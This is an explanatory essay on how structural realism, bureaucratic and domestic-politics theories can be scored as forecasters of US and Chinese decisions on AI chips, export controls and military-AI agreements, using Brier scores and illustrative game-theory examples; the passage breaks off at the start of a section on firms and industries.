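# Which Theories of State Behavior Best Predict Great-Power Decisions About Advanced AI

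## What is to be predicted, and how a theory can be scored

Decisions by the US and Chinese governments affect how quickly advanced AI develops, who can get it and how armed forces use it. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models and the computing equipment needed to build and run them. Anyone who forecasts those decisions relies, openly or not, on some theory of why states act as they do. Structural realists hold that the lack of a world government and the distribution of power among states drive how great powers behave. Domestic-politics theorists emphasize agencies and firms, voters or elites, and leaders' hold on office. An older tradition holds that each people has a lasting national character. Its modern successor is the study of strategic culture, the beliefs and habits about force and rivalry that a state's elite inherits and passes on. These theories sometimes imply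 different forecasts about the same decision, and they can then be scored against what the government does.

### Four kinds of decision

One thing governments decide is how fast to build. The White House web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, lists a July 2025 presidential order to speed up federal permits for data centers. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), President Trump answered a day later that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins".

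Great powers also decide what to deny a rival. Chinese companies had been getting around earlier US limits on chip sales by renting time on American chips in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes off this route. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

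On the same day, Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the two reached an understanding about what AI should not do. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of it. Two months earlier, they had agreed to open a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Washington thus tightened a control and struck a deal with the same rival on the same day. A forecaster who had predicted only that relations would "worsen" could have cited the first event as a success, and one who had predicted only that they would "improve" could have cited the second, so each kind of decision needs its own forecasts.

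The last thing to predict is how states act in a compute crisis, a confrontation between states over chips, chip factories, data centers or the materials they need. China put export controls on certain rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial uses, in April 2025 and widened them sharply that October. After a Trump–Xi summit in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing has since extended the pause to January 10, 2027. The two countries bargain over minerals and chips together. In July 2025 the United States dropped license requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

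### Why so many of these decisions concern chips

Compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models, is the part of AI that states can most easily count and block. Algorithms can spread through published papers or the engineers who know them, and anyone who holds a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can copy them as a file. Chips are physical objects with measurable speeds, and they have to cross borders. Making them also takes a long chain of specialized steps and suppliers, including design software, lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory, and packaging, so a government with influence over one link can hold up the whole chain.

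Export controls, which require a government license to sell listed goods or services abroad, make use of this. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. It keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which sales need a special license, and since 2022 it has also required a license to export chips above set performance thresholds to China, whoever the buyer is. It also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The November 2026 rule extends the counting to rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's operations per second with the number of bits each operation handles. The same rule abolished an earlier control category for model weights, while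 BIS kept adding controls on chips.

Chips are easier to count than to keep out of China. When BIS restricted two of Nvidia's leading chips in October 2022, the company made versions for China that fell under the limit by slowing the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS changed its thresholds a year later to cover those versions, and Nvidia designed another set. The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese firms doing much the same, including one that recalculated its chips' features so that they fell below the threshold.

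### Levels of analysis

Political scientists sort explanations of state behavior by where the main cause lies. In *Theories of International Relations*, Robert Jervis traces this scheme to Kenneth Waltz, who distinguished three "images" of the causes of war, and J. David Singer, who renamed them levels of analysis. At the level of the international system, the causes are the absence of any authority above states and the number and strength of the great powers. At the state level, they are a state's regime, institutions and internal interests. At the lowest level, the individual, they are human nature in general or the beliefs and temperament of particular leaders.

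Structural realism belongs to the system level and domestic-politics theories mostly to the state level, although a leader's fear of losing office operates at the individual level. National character is a claim about people. Strategic culture is harder to place, because individuals hold the beliefs but an entire elite shares them, and Jervis treats a country's political culture alongside state-level explanations. Some scholars, such as neoclassical realists, combine levels on purpose. They think international pressure sets the direction of policy while domestic factors shape its timing and form.

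The scheme is useful to a forecaster because each level calls for a different comparison. If leaders matter most, policy should change when a leader with different views takes power. If the type of state matters most, policy should stay fairly steady under one regime and differ between regimes. If the system matters most, rivals as different as the United States and China should behave similarly when they are in similar positions. Jervis gives a case that counts against the first idea. John Foster Dulles campaigned in 1952 for a more dynamic policy against communism, but as secretary of state two years later he rejected the military chiefs' request for such a policy, saying that experience had shown how hard it was to go much further.

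### Explanation, retrodiction and prediction

Explaining an event means saying why it happened. Retrodicting a past event is more demanding, because the analyst must derive it from a theory, showing that the theory's premises lead to this outcome and rule out the alternatives or make them unlikely. Predicting an event means deriving it from a theory before anyone knows the outcome.

A state's decision is easy to explain once it is known. Jervis, for example, finds an explanation for the 2003 American invasion of Iraq at every level of analysis. Many observers credit or blame George W. Bush's personality, though the one careful counterfactual study concluded that Al Gore would have acted in much the same way. The historian John Lewis Gaddis points to a long American habit of preventive action. Marxists see a drive to keep the world open to American capital. Other scholars answer that great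 powers with no strong adversary usually expand, whatever their politics. All of these accounts fit the invasion, but that does little to help anyone choose among them, since each was proposed by someone who already knew the outcome.

Retrodiction has the same weakness in a milder form. An analyst who knows the outcome can unintentionally choose premises that lead to it. The choice of cases can also mislead. Jervis warns against studying only cases in which the thing to be explained occurred. To learn why some crises end in war, one also has to study those that ended peacefully. A record of chip controls therefore needs to include measures BIS held back as well as rules it issued. BIS reportedly held back some measures against China during the 2025 tariff talks, and leaving those decisions out would overstate the accuracy of a theory that predicts Washington will always deny its rival whatever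 it can.

A worse problem arises when a theory fits whatever happens. Suppose an analyst says only that the United States will act to preserve its power over China. The analyst can explain a blocked chip sale as slowing a rival and an approved one as keeping Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, which is how some participants in the American debate do defend chip sales. The analyst is never wrong, but has given no reason to expect a block rather than a sale, which amounts to a forecast of 50% for each. Whichever happens cannot count in the theory's favor, because evidence supports a theory only to the extent that the theory made it more likely than its rivals did (the idea behind Bayesian weighting).

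### From a claim to a dated probability

To test a theory's claim, someone has to attach it to a question that events will settle. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of research on forecasting, calls such questions resolvable: they have clear, observable criteria and a deadline. "What's going to happen in the Russo-Ukrainian war?" is not resolvable, but a question about whether deaths will pass 100,000 in a given year is. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, apply what they call the clairvoyance test, which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what its words mean. Their question about which countries would become nuclear powers specified an official declaration backed by at least one verifiable test explosion.

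For example, the question of whether both sides will keep the Shenzhen understanding fails this test. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and, in the same remarks, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These are different promises, so a clairvoyant would have to ask which one was meant.

Chip sales are easier to work with. A structural realist claims that a leading state will not sell its closest rival the means to catch up. In November 2026 Bessent named Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced chip that China could buy under license, which provides a baseline. Forecasters could be asked whether, by June 30, 2027, the US government will license for sale in China any chip with a higher total processing performance than the H200, as shown by a Commerce Department notice or the seller's own public filings. The structural realist might say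 10%, and someone who thinks that Nvidia's influence in Washington decides such matters might say 35%. Both figures are invented. The weakest point of the procedure is that no theory of state behavior yields a number by itself, so a person has to supply it. The score therefore reflects both the theory and the judgment of whoever applied it, and a fair test needs several forecasters for each theory, who write down their reasoning before the event.

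### The Brier score and what it must beat

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Some studies add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

| Forecast probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
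|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so. Claiming 90% to look decisive worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast would get. A single result is weak evidence of skill, however, because a forecaster whose 90% forecasts are well calibrated will still score 0.81 on about one in ten of them.

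A theory's score has to be compared with what a forecaster could have scored without any theory. One baseline is the no-change forecast, which assumes that today's policy will still be in place on the closing date. The other is the base rate, the share of comparable past periods or cases in which the event occurred. Both are harder to beat than they look, as experts in Tetlock's earlier tournaments found. Suppose that BIS tightens its chip rules in two of the next ten quarters. A no-change forecaster says 0% every quarter and averages 0.20. A forecaster who knows that tightening has come in about a fifth of past quarters says 20% every time and averages 0.16. A theorist who is sure that rivalry pushes toward more controls, and says 50% every quarter, averages 0.25, which is worse than both even though the theorist had the direction right. To improve on the base rate, a theory has to help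 its user distinguish the two quarters with tightening from the other eight.

The base rate also shows which correct forecasts deserve no credit. BIS tightened some control on chips for China every year from 2022 to 2026, so forecasting that it will do so again in 2027 requires no theory. In 2025 it also loosened some controls, so forecasts of tightening and of loosening would both have been correct. Questions have to be narrow enough that opposite forecasts cannot both come true.

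### Risk that builds up over years

Some of the events that matter most, such as a blockade of Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chipmaking takes place, are unlikely in any one year but less so over a decade. If the chance in each year is f, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 - f, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one occurrence is what remains:

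1 - (1 - f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues use the example of nuclear war, where a 1% annual risk would become 63.4% over a century. They describe two common mistakes, adding the annual risks (which gives 100%) and averaging them (which gives 1%). The errors are smaller over shorter periods but still matter. A 5% annual risk becomes 40% over ten years, while adding gives 50% and averaging gives 5%.

The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. Neither assumption is safe for AI, where the balance between the two countries can shift within months. If the yearly risk changes, the forecaster multiplies together each year's probability that the event does not happen, then subtracts the result from 1. Risks of 2%, 4% and 6% in successive years give 1 - (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.94), or about 11.6%.

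The inverse of the formula converts a long-range forecast into a yearly one that can be scored every year. A 30% chance of a blockade over five years implies about 6.9% a year, and a 60% chance implies about 16.7%. After one year without a blockade, the first forecaster scores 0.005 and the second 0.028. The first forecaster has the better score, but the difference is so small that it would take many years, or many separate questions, to show which of them had the better theory.

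## Structural realism: the balance of power decides

States with very different governments, beliefs and leaders have armed against one another for centuries. Kenneth Waltz thought that these traits vary too much to explain such a consistent pattern. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he looked for the explanation in the system that all states share (Quinn 2018, *Realisms*). Most later structural realists have refined that argument.

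### Waltz's argument

Waltz begins with the lack of a world government. A court can punish a firm that breaks a contract, but no higher authority can punish a great power that breaks a treaty. Realists call this condition anarchy, though they do not mean disorder. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Relevance of Realism* quotes Waltz's view that under anarchy "a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy". In his view, the spread of democracy does not change this.

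He also assumes that states want to survive. Governments want many other things, but as Quinn explains, they can pursue those only if the state survives. The assumption is a deliberate simplification, like economists' assumption that firms maximize profit.

Finally, power is uneven, and the number of states with a large share of it matters a great deal. With several great powers, each relies partly on allies, which Waltz calls external balancing. With only two, no ally is strong enough to make up for a weakness, so each must build up its own strength (internal balancing). Waltz thought two great powers were less likely to fight each other than several would be because, as Jervis explains, small allies cannot so easily drag them into a war. If the United States and China are the only great powers in AI, a follower of Waltz would watch their chip plants and data centers more closely than their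 alliances.

Waltz concludes from these premises that states tend to balance against any concentration of power that could come to dominate them. They also imitate what works. In a competitive market, he writes, rivals soon copy whoever builds a better mousetrap. Not every state has to understand this logic. Some that ignore danger lose their independence, and others suffer for their mistakes and either learn from them or fall behind. As a result, Waltz (1996) writes in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, "states similarly placed behave similarly despite their internal differences".

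The historical record supports only part of this. Quinn reports that Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent conceded in a 2016 study that the evidence for balancing through alliances is shaky. They found that great powers have much more regularly armed themselves and copied their rivals' military organization and doctrine.

### Offensive and defensive realism

Waltz's premises do not settle how much power is enough. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, the best-known offensive realist, answers that a state should get as much as it can. Other states' intentions are hidden and may change, and no one will rescue a state in trouble, so even a state that is content with the world as it is would be safest dominating its own region.

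Defensive realists such as Jervis think this strategy is often self-defeating. A rapid build-up is expensive and frightens states that meant no harm into arming themselves. A sensible state therefore seeks security and stops adding power when more would make it less safe.

Offensive and defensive realists agree about anarchy, survival and uncertainty. They disagree over whether a government can learn enough about a rival's intentions to act on them, and over whether extra power still brings safety once the rival has responded. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, applies this debate to technology. It describes Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim's 2018 argument that a rising state has to innovate to keep growing and that the dominant state will probably respond by cutting off the rising state's supply of technology. Four years later the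 United States restricted chip sales to China. Kot objects that such accounts leave out how each side reacts to the other. A defensive realist thinks it may be irrational to ignore a rival's credible signs of restraint, whereas an offensive realist would discount them because intentions can change.

### The security dilemma in numbers

Defensive realists attribute much of great-power rivalry to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. A simple game shows how this can happen even when both states would prefer not to race. Each state chooses to restrain itself or to build. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

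| | China restrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best (worth 4 to each), but a state that restrains itself alone gets the worst result (0). If Washington thinks China will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to the United States and building is worth 3p + 2(1 - p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if p is above two-thirds. If Washington is 60% confident, restraint is worth 2.4 and building 2.6, so it builds. Beijing reasons in the same way, so both build and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get from mutual restraint.

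An offensive realist would dispute the value of 3 for building alone. If dominance is the best guarantee of survival, building alone should be worth more than the 4 assigned to mutual restraint, say 5. Building is then worth 2 + 3p, which is higher than 4p for every value of p, so no reassurance from China can change the American choice. Much of the disagreement between the schools is over whether building alone is worth more than mutual restraint.

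Now suppose that each state can tell whether the other is acquiring offensive or only defensive weapons. A state that has held back will notice an offensive build-up early and can respond, so holding back while the other builds is less disastrous (worth 1.5, say, instead of 0). The builder also gains less from its head start (2.5 instead of 3). Restraint is now worth 1.5 + 2.5p and building 2 + 0.5p, so restraint is better whenever p is above one-quarter. At the same 60% confidence, restraint is worth 3.0 and building 2.3, and both states hold back. A state that wants only safety can also buy only defenses. An aggressor would find these inadequate, so buying them gives the state's rival a reason to raise p.

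### Kot on AI's civil and military uses

Kot argues that AI makes this kind of recognition difficult. Kot uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily a rival can tell whether a technology's owner intends to use it for civil or military purposes. Inspectors can trace uranium, which is a sensitive material, but the data, algorithms and chips that go into AI serve almost any purpose. The more general a model's abilities are, the more easily its owner can switch it from civil to military use. Governments can count chips, but they cannot tell from the count what the chips are for.

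The technology cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chipmaking has troubled Washington less than China's progress has. Kot attributes the difference to how outsiders see a country's political economy. They are more suspicious where private firms seem to answer to the state and where civil and military industries are closely connected. The thesis predicts that US export controls will be stricter the more American officials see these features in China.

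Kot tests this on the Entity List. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entities listed for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 to 712, an increase that made up 66% of all Chinese additions. The country-wide controls of October 2022 covered even unmodified commercial chips, because officials no longer believed they could tell civilian buyers from military ones.

The timing fits, but Kot uses the strictness of export controls to measure how threatened Washington feels, so the thesis cannot show separately that the feeling produced the controls. Hostility may also cause both the controls and the suspicion. After China entered the Korean War, the United States embargoed all trade with it, without trying to distinguish civil from military goods. Kot acknowledges this problem and proposes comparing two equally hostile periods, one in which China's civil and military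 sectors were harder to tell apart than in the other, but doubts that such a pair exists. The thesis also examines only American perceptions of China. Beijing could have the same suspicions about the United States, since research that Kot cites finds public and private institutions more deeply mixed in American defense innovation than in China's.

Kot's argument also has a theoretical difficulty, because it builds on defensive realism but relies on the relationship between a state and its firms, which is a domestic matter. Waltz objected to a similar move by Stephen Walt, who had argued that states balance against threats and not simply against power. Waltz wrote that including threats adds facts about individual states to a theory of the international system and so turns it into a different theory. If Kot is right, a forecaster who tracks only the balance of power will miss part of what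 drives export controls.

### Relative gains

A deal that benefits both sides can still fail under anarchy, because each has to ask what the other will do with its share. Realists call this a concern for relative gains, meaning what a state gets compared with what its rival gets. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco put it in a formula:

U = V - k(W - V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. k is higher when the rival is a likely enemy. Suppose a chip sale would gain the United States 4 and China 6. With k at 1, the United States values the deal at 4 - 1 × (6 - 4) = 2 and accepts. With k at 3, it values the deal at 4 - 3 × (6 - 4) = -2 and refuses, although it would have made money.

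The answer changes if China can buy nearly as good a chip elsewhere. Suppose it would gain 5 from another supplier while the United States gained nothing. With k still at 3, refusing is now worth 0 - 3(5 - 0) = -15, much worse than the -2 from selling. A government can therefore care intensely about relative gains and still approve a sale. This reasoning supports denying a rival only what it can't get elsewhere. To predict a decision this way, a forecaster must also estimate k from evidence other than the decision itself.

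### Power transition theory

Power transition theorists focus more on how fast power is shifting than on how it is distributed today. Following A. F. K. Organski, who began the tradition in 1958, they expect the danger of war to be greatest when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state. They disagree with Waltz, who thought two evenly matched great powers were fairly stable.

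*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) applies power transition theory to the United States and China. It argues that scholars tend to treat AI as a separate capability, like a new weapon, when it may change the sources of power. In the theory, these sources are a country's population, its economy and its government's political capacity. AI, as a general-purpose technology, could affect all three.

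An invented example shows how the timing of a power transition depends on which country AI helps more. If a challenger has 80% of the leader's power and grows by 4% a year against the leader's 2%, it draws level in about eleven and a half years. If AI raises only the challenger's growth, to 7%, it draws level in less than five years. If AI instead raises only the leader's growth, to 5%, the gap widens and there is no transition. The 2026 paper makes a conceptual case, so a forecaster still has to estimate which country will gain more from AI. It may not be the country with the better model. Kot cites research by Jeffrey Ding suggesting that spreading a general-purpose technology through an economy adds more to national power in the long run than having the most advanced version.

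### Can anyone score the theory on decisions?

Waltz denied that his theory could predict what a particular government will do. When Colin Elman asked in 1996 why realists should not build theories of foreign policy, Waltz replied, "My old horse cannot run the course and will lose if it tries." He compared great powers to the few large firms in an oligopoly. Economists can predict how firms behave in a perfectly competitive market because those firms have to do what the market requires, but oligopolists have more choice, so economists need a separate theory of the firm. Similarly, he thought international pressure explains a state's conduct only when it outweighs the state's internal disposition, "which seldom happens".

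If that is right, a poor Brier score on chip licenses does not refute Waltz. His theory can still be wrong about broad patterns of behavior. In *Correspondence* (Elman and Schroeder 1995), Elman's side argued that the historian Paul Schroeder had produced evidence that states in the aggregate do not balance, which contradicts one of Waltz's predictions. But a claim about many states over centuries is not much use for forecasting what two of them will do in the next five years.

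Mearsheimer and the defensive realists go further by describing how a state should respond to its situation and expecting most states to do so. Forecasters can test these versions against actual decisions if they say beforehand where external pressure should prevail. Otherwise, a realist could blame every wrong prediction on domestic politics. Neoclassical realists try to predict the influence of domestic politics too.

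### Does realism need rational states?

Quinn points out that Waltz's theory allows for great powers that seem to act foolishly. It does not require every state to choose well, because competition punishes those that choose badly. But this process takes a long time and rarely destroys a great power, so anyone using the theory to forecast next year's decisions has to assume that leaders will see the competitive pressure and respond to it.

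Mearsheimer and Rosato defended that assumption in their 2023 book *How States Think*. They call a state rational if its policy rests on a credible theory of how the world works and results from real deliberation, whether or not the policy succeeds. *What Makes a State Rational?* (Gluck, 2023) reports that they reexamined ten decisions others had called irrational, including the American escalation in Vietnam, and found all ten rational. They judged only four other cases irrational.

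Gluck found the evidence thin. The book records that President Johnson met his advisers about Vietnam but gives almost no detail of what they discussed, and a meeting alone does not prove deliberation. Critics continued the argument in the journal *Critical Review*. Kertzer (2024), in *How Political Psychologists Think*, argued that the book treats psychologists who revise particular assumptions about decision-making as if they rejected rationality altogether, and that its conclusions go beyond its evidence. Mearsheimer and Rosato (2024), in *Homo Theoreticus*, answered the conceptual and empirical criticisms and maintained that the existing literature on rational actors is inadequate.

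Even if *How States Think* is right, it helps forecasting only a little. Its list of credible theories includes liberal and constructivist ones as well as realism, so a government could pass its test while trusting in trade or shared norms. Kot distinguishes between a rational procedure, which the book defends, and a policy that actually suits the state's goals and circumstances, which structural realists need. The book also maintains that no one can work out probabilities in international politics, which would rule out most of the forecasting this debate is supposed to help. Gluck replies that the United States rightly spends more on preventing terrorism than on preparing for a British landing in Massachusetts, because terrorism is more likely.

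A better defense of realism is an argument Kot takes from the political scientist Charles Glaser, that an arms race may result from a dangerous world rather than bad policy. Anyone who blames the race on lobbyists or misjudgment therefore needs some idea of what a sensible state would have done in the same position, and realism provides one.

### The general expectation for AI

Structural realists expect the United States and China to build AI quickly, copy each other's successes and reduce their dependence on each other's supplies, whoever governs in either capital. They expect the leader to withhold what its rival cannot get elsewhere, and both to distrust any promise they cannot check. Defensive realists see more room for restraint, though less than with missiles, because AI is harder to count and its capabilities are harder to assess (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026). Their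 paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also questions whether China is yet racing to build AI far more capable than people, and notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. If that is right, the two governments feel less pressure than offensive realists suppose, or are responding to it slowly. A decisive lead might also end anarchy by putting one state in charge of the rest. Realists would then have to give up the theory, since Waltz accepted in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed.

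## Domestic politics: leaders, agencies, firms and voters decide

In 2025 the United States loosened some of its controls on chip technology for China and tightened others. The balance of power between the two countries shifts more slowly than that, so it can hardly explain the changes on its own. Domestic-politics theorists look for the cause inside the government and among the people who can pressure it. They also have an advantage on the questions that forecasters can score, which are usually about timing and detail. International pressure may lead Washington to restrict chips, but an official still has to choose the threshold and the date.

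### Agencies, routines and the Cuban missile crisis

The usual starting point is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, published as an article in 1969 and as the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971. In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy spent a week debating the response with a group of advisers known as the ExCom, then ordered a naval blockade instead of an air strike. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

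Most accounts treated the 1962 US blockade of Cuba as the choice of a single rational actor. It was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than bombing, and it gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to turn his ships around. Graham Allison called this kind of explanation Model I. He thought it left out much of what had happened, so he analyzed the crisis twice more.

In Model II, a government is a collection of large organizations that follow routines. On September 10, a day after a U-2 went down over mainland China, the committee that approved spy flights, fearing the loss of another plane, routed flights away from western Cuba, where the Soviets were putting missiles. The committee reversed itself on October 4, but the Air Force and the CIA then argued over whose pilots should fly, and the flight that found the missiles did not happen until October 14. Kennedy thought he might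 have chosen less prudently if the pictures had reached him a week later.

Allison's forecasting rule from this model is that an organization will probably do tomorrow what it is doing today, with small changes. To improve on this no-change forecast, a forecaster needs to know the particular procedure an organization follows. For example, the interagency committee that maintains the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so the list should grow more easily than it shrinks. Structural realists also expect the list to grow while the rivalry lasts. The two forecasts differ during a thaw in relations, when a single department could hold up removals that a trade deal seemed to require, unless the president stepped in.

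However, routines do not make a government predictable in general. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out that a simple routine can produce complicated behavior if it responds to many inputs. For example, a fire brigade's routine responds to the location of the alarm. They add that the Navy could not have mounted a blockade without routines.

Model III is bureaucratic politics, in which policy results from bargaining among officials with different posts and interests. Its best-known maxim is "where you stand depends on where you sit". Kennedy at first wanted an air strike on the missiles alone. While he was away campaigning, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the president's brother Robert and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen together backed a blockade. The military chiefs and the head of the CIA wanted to bomb. The Air Force told Kennedy that it could not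 guarantee to destroy every missile and planned a much larger raid of up to 500 sorties, partly because it had classed the missiles as mobile. A week later civilian experts worked out that moving them would take six days, which made a limited strike look feasible, but by then the blockade was in place. Allison concluded that the outcome had depended on which officials took part in the discussions and on an estimate that nobody had checked in time.

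American chip policy gives agencies many opportunities for this kind of bargaining. Commerce runs the export controls, the Pentagon has to plan for a war with China, and Treasury has led trade talks with Beijing and clashed with Commerce over chips.

Allison also used his models to make a forecast during the Vietnam War. Model I implied that bombing would increase North Vietnam's losses and so make surrender more likely. Models II and III led him to expect surrender only some time after the war had stopped being worth fighting, and only once a different group held power in Hanoi. He warned that bombing might even make surrender less likely. He was right to doubt the bombing, but he had used all three models to predict when North Vietnam would surrender, and it instead won the war in 1975.

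### How ministries, provinces and party bodies bargain in China

Government bodies also bargain with one another in states without competitive elections. In a 1988 book on Chinese policymaking, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described authority below the very top as split among many bodies. This is in large part because a ministry in Beijing and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. An official whose project needs both to agree has to offer each something or persuade someone higher up to settle the matter. Lieberthal later called the system "fragmented authoritarianism".

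The seven-member Standing Committee of the Communist Party's Politburo is at the top of China's political system. Party commissions coordinate policy across the ministries, which belong to the State Council, China's cabinet. Several of these bodies make decisions that affect AI. The National Development and Reform Commission plans large investments, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip industry. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, including those on rare earths. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services and is also the office of a party commission. Their interests can conflict. Officials responsible for the chip industry have reason to want Chinese AI firms to buy Chinese chips, even when American ones are better, while officials responsible for AI have reason to want the best chips available.

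The party promotes provincial leaders partly on results, so they compete to build whatever Beijing has declared a priority. One company began building a huge chip plant in Wuhan with a district government's backing, but the project collapsed in 2020 and 2021 without making a chip.

Xi Jinping has reduced this bargaining, though unevenly. In 2018 the party turned several informal coordinating groups into permanent commissions chaired by Xi, and the legislature abolished the presidential term limit. In 2022 Xi filled the Standing Committee with allies, and in 2023 the party set up a commission to direct science and technology. An official who loses an argument now has few powerful patrons to appeal to. But in July 2025 Xi complained that provinces kept proposing the same projects in AI, computing power and electric cars, and asked whether every province needed to develop them. His complaint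 suggests that officials do not simply carry out a central plan.

Xi therefore seems to control the direction of policy more tightly than how officials carry it out. To predict a summit concession, a forecaster mainly needs to know what Xi wants, but provincial incentives matter more for predicting how many data centers China will build and how many will stand idle. Outsiders see little of the argument in either case and may learn of a dispute only when a policy changes, whereas American disputes often reach the newspapers within days.

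### Deals that have to win approval at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) argues that domestic politics sometimes drives international relations and sometimes the reverse, and that it is more useful to ask when and how each happens. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some officials already favored the step that foreigners were demanding but were too weak to get it adopted. The summit gave them the support they needed.

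A leader in international talks must negotiate at home at the same time, because any agreement also has to be ratified there. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, ratification can be formal, like a Senate vote, or informal, like the cooperation of the agencies and firms that have to carry out the deal. Putnam called the set of agreements that one side could ratify its win-set.

In an invented example, 0 stands for a complete ban on selling AI chips to China and 100 for unrestricted sales. Congress will tolerate anything up to 45, and China's leaders want at least 35 in return for their minerals. Negotiators can settle anywhere from 35 to 45. If Congress lowers its limit to 38, a deal is still possible, and it will be closer to what the American side wanted, because its negotiators can truthfully say they can go no further. If the limit falls to 30, there is no deal, even if both presidents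 want one.

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, so presidents often make agreements that are not treaties. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 needed no vote. *The Ratification Premium* describes other ways that even democratic leaders get around domestic constraints, such as making deals with other elites or designing a policy so that voters find it harder to hold them to account. Barack Obama, for instance, promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while he was seeking Senate approval of New START, a 2010 arms treaty with Russia. To forecast an AI agreement, it helps to know what its opponents would accept in exchange for their support.

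Xi does not face an independent legislature. That makes it easier for him to sign an agreement, but it also gives his negotiators a weaker excuse for refusing a concession. They can still point to nationalist opinion or the army, although the other side may not believe them.

How far Putnam's account applies beyond cases like Bonn is open to dispute. Milne (2011) challenged the account in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, using archival research on the Vietnam peace talks.

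### Leaders with large and small coalitions

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues built a theory on the assumption that leaders want above all to stay in power. In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and posts, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as security and economic growth.

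The choice between private rewards and public goods depends largely on the coalition's size. Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend, and spending it all on public goods would give every citizen a benefit worth 1. Dividing the money among 10 supporters would give each of them 10, so the leader would choose private rewards. With 1,000 supporters, each would get only 0.1, so the leader would choose public goods. In this invented example, the two options are equally valuable to supporters when the coalition has 100 members.

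An American president depends on a coalition of tens of millions of voters, while Xi depends on a far smaller group of senior figures in the party, the army and the security services. The theory implies that Beijing can therefore hold out longer in a dispute over chips and minerals. If a shortage of advanced chips slows Chinese AI firms, Xi can still keep key supporters content with appointments and subsidies. A president whose voters lose work because factories have run out of rare-earth magnets cannot compensate them in a similar way, and so should want a settlement sooner.

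The theory is more useful for forecasting stability than changes of policy. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, expects political institutions to be most stable at the two extremes. Governments with very small coalitions provide so few public goods that their opponents cannot organize, and those with very large coalitions provide enough that few people want to rebel. Neither country's coalition should therefore change much in size, so coalition size cannot explain why Washington blocked a chip one year and licensed it the next. The theory is also harder to apply to Trump's second term. The Constitution bars him from winning a third, so a forecaster has to assume that he cares about his party's survival, or his influence over it, instead of his own reelection.

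### Firms and industries

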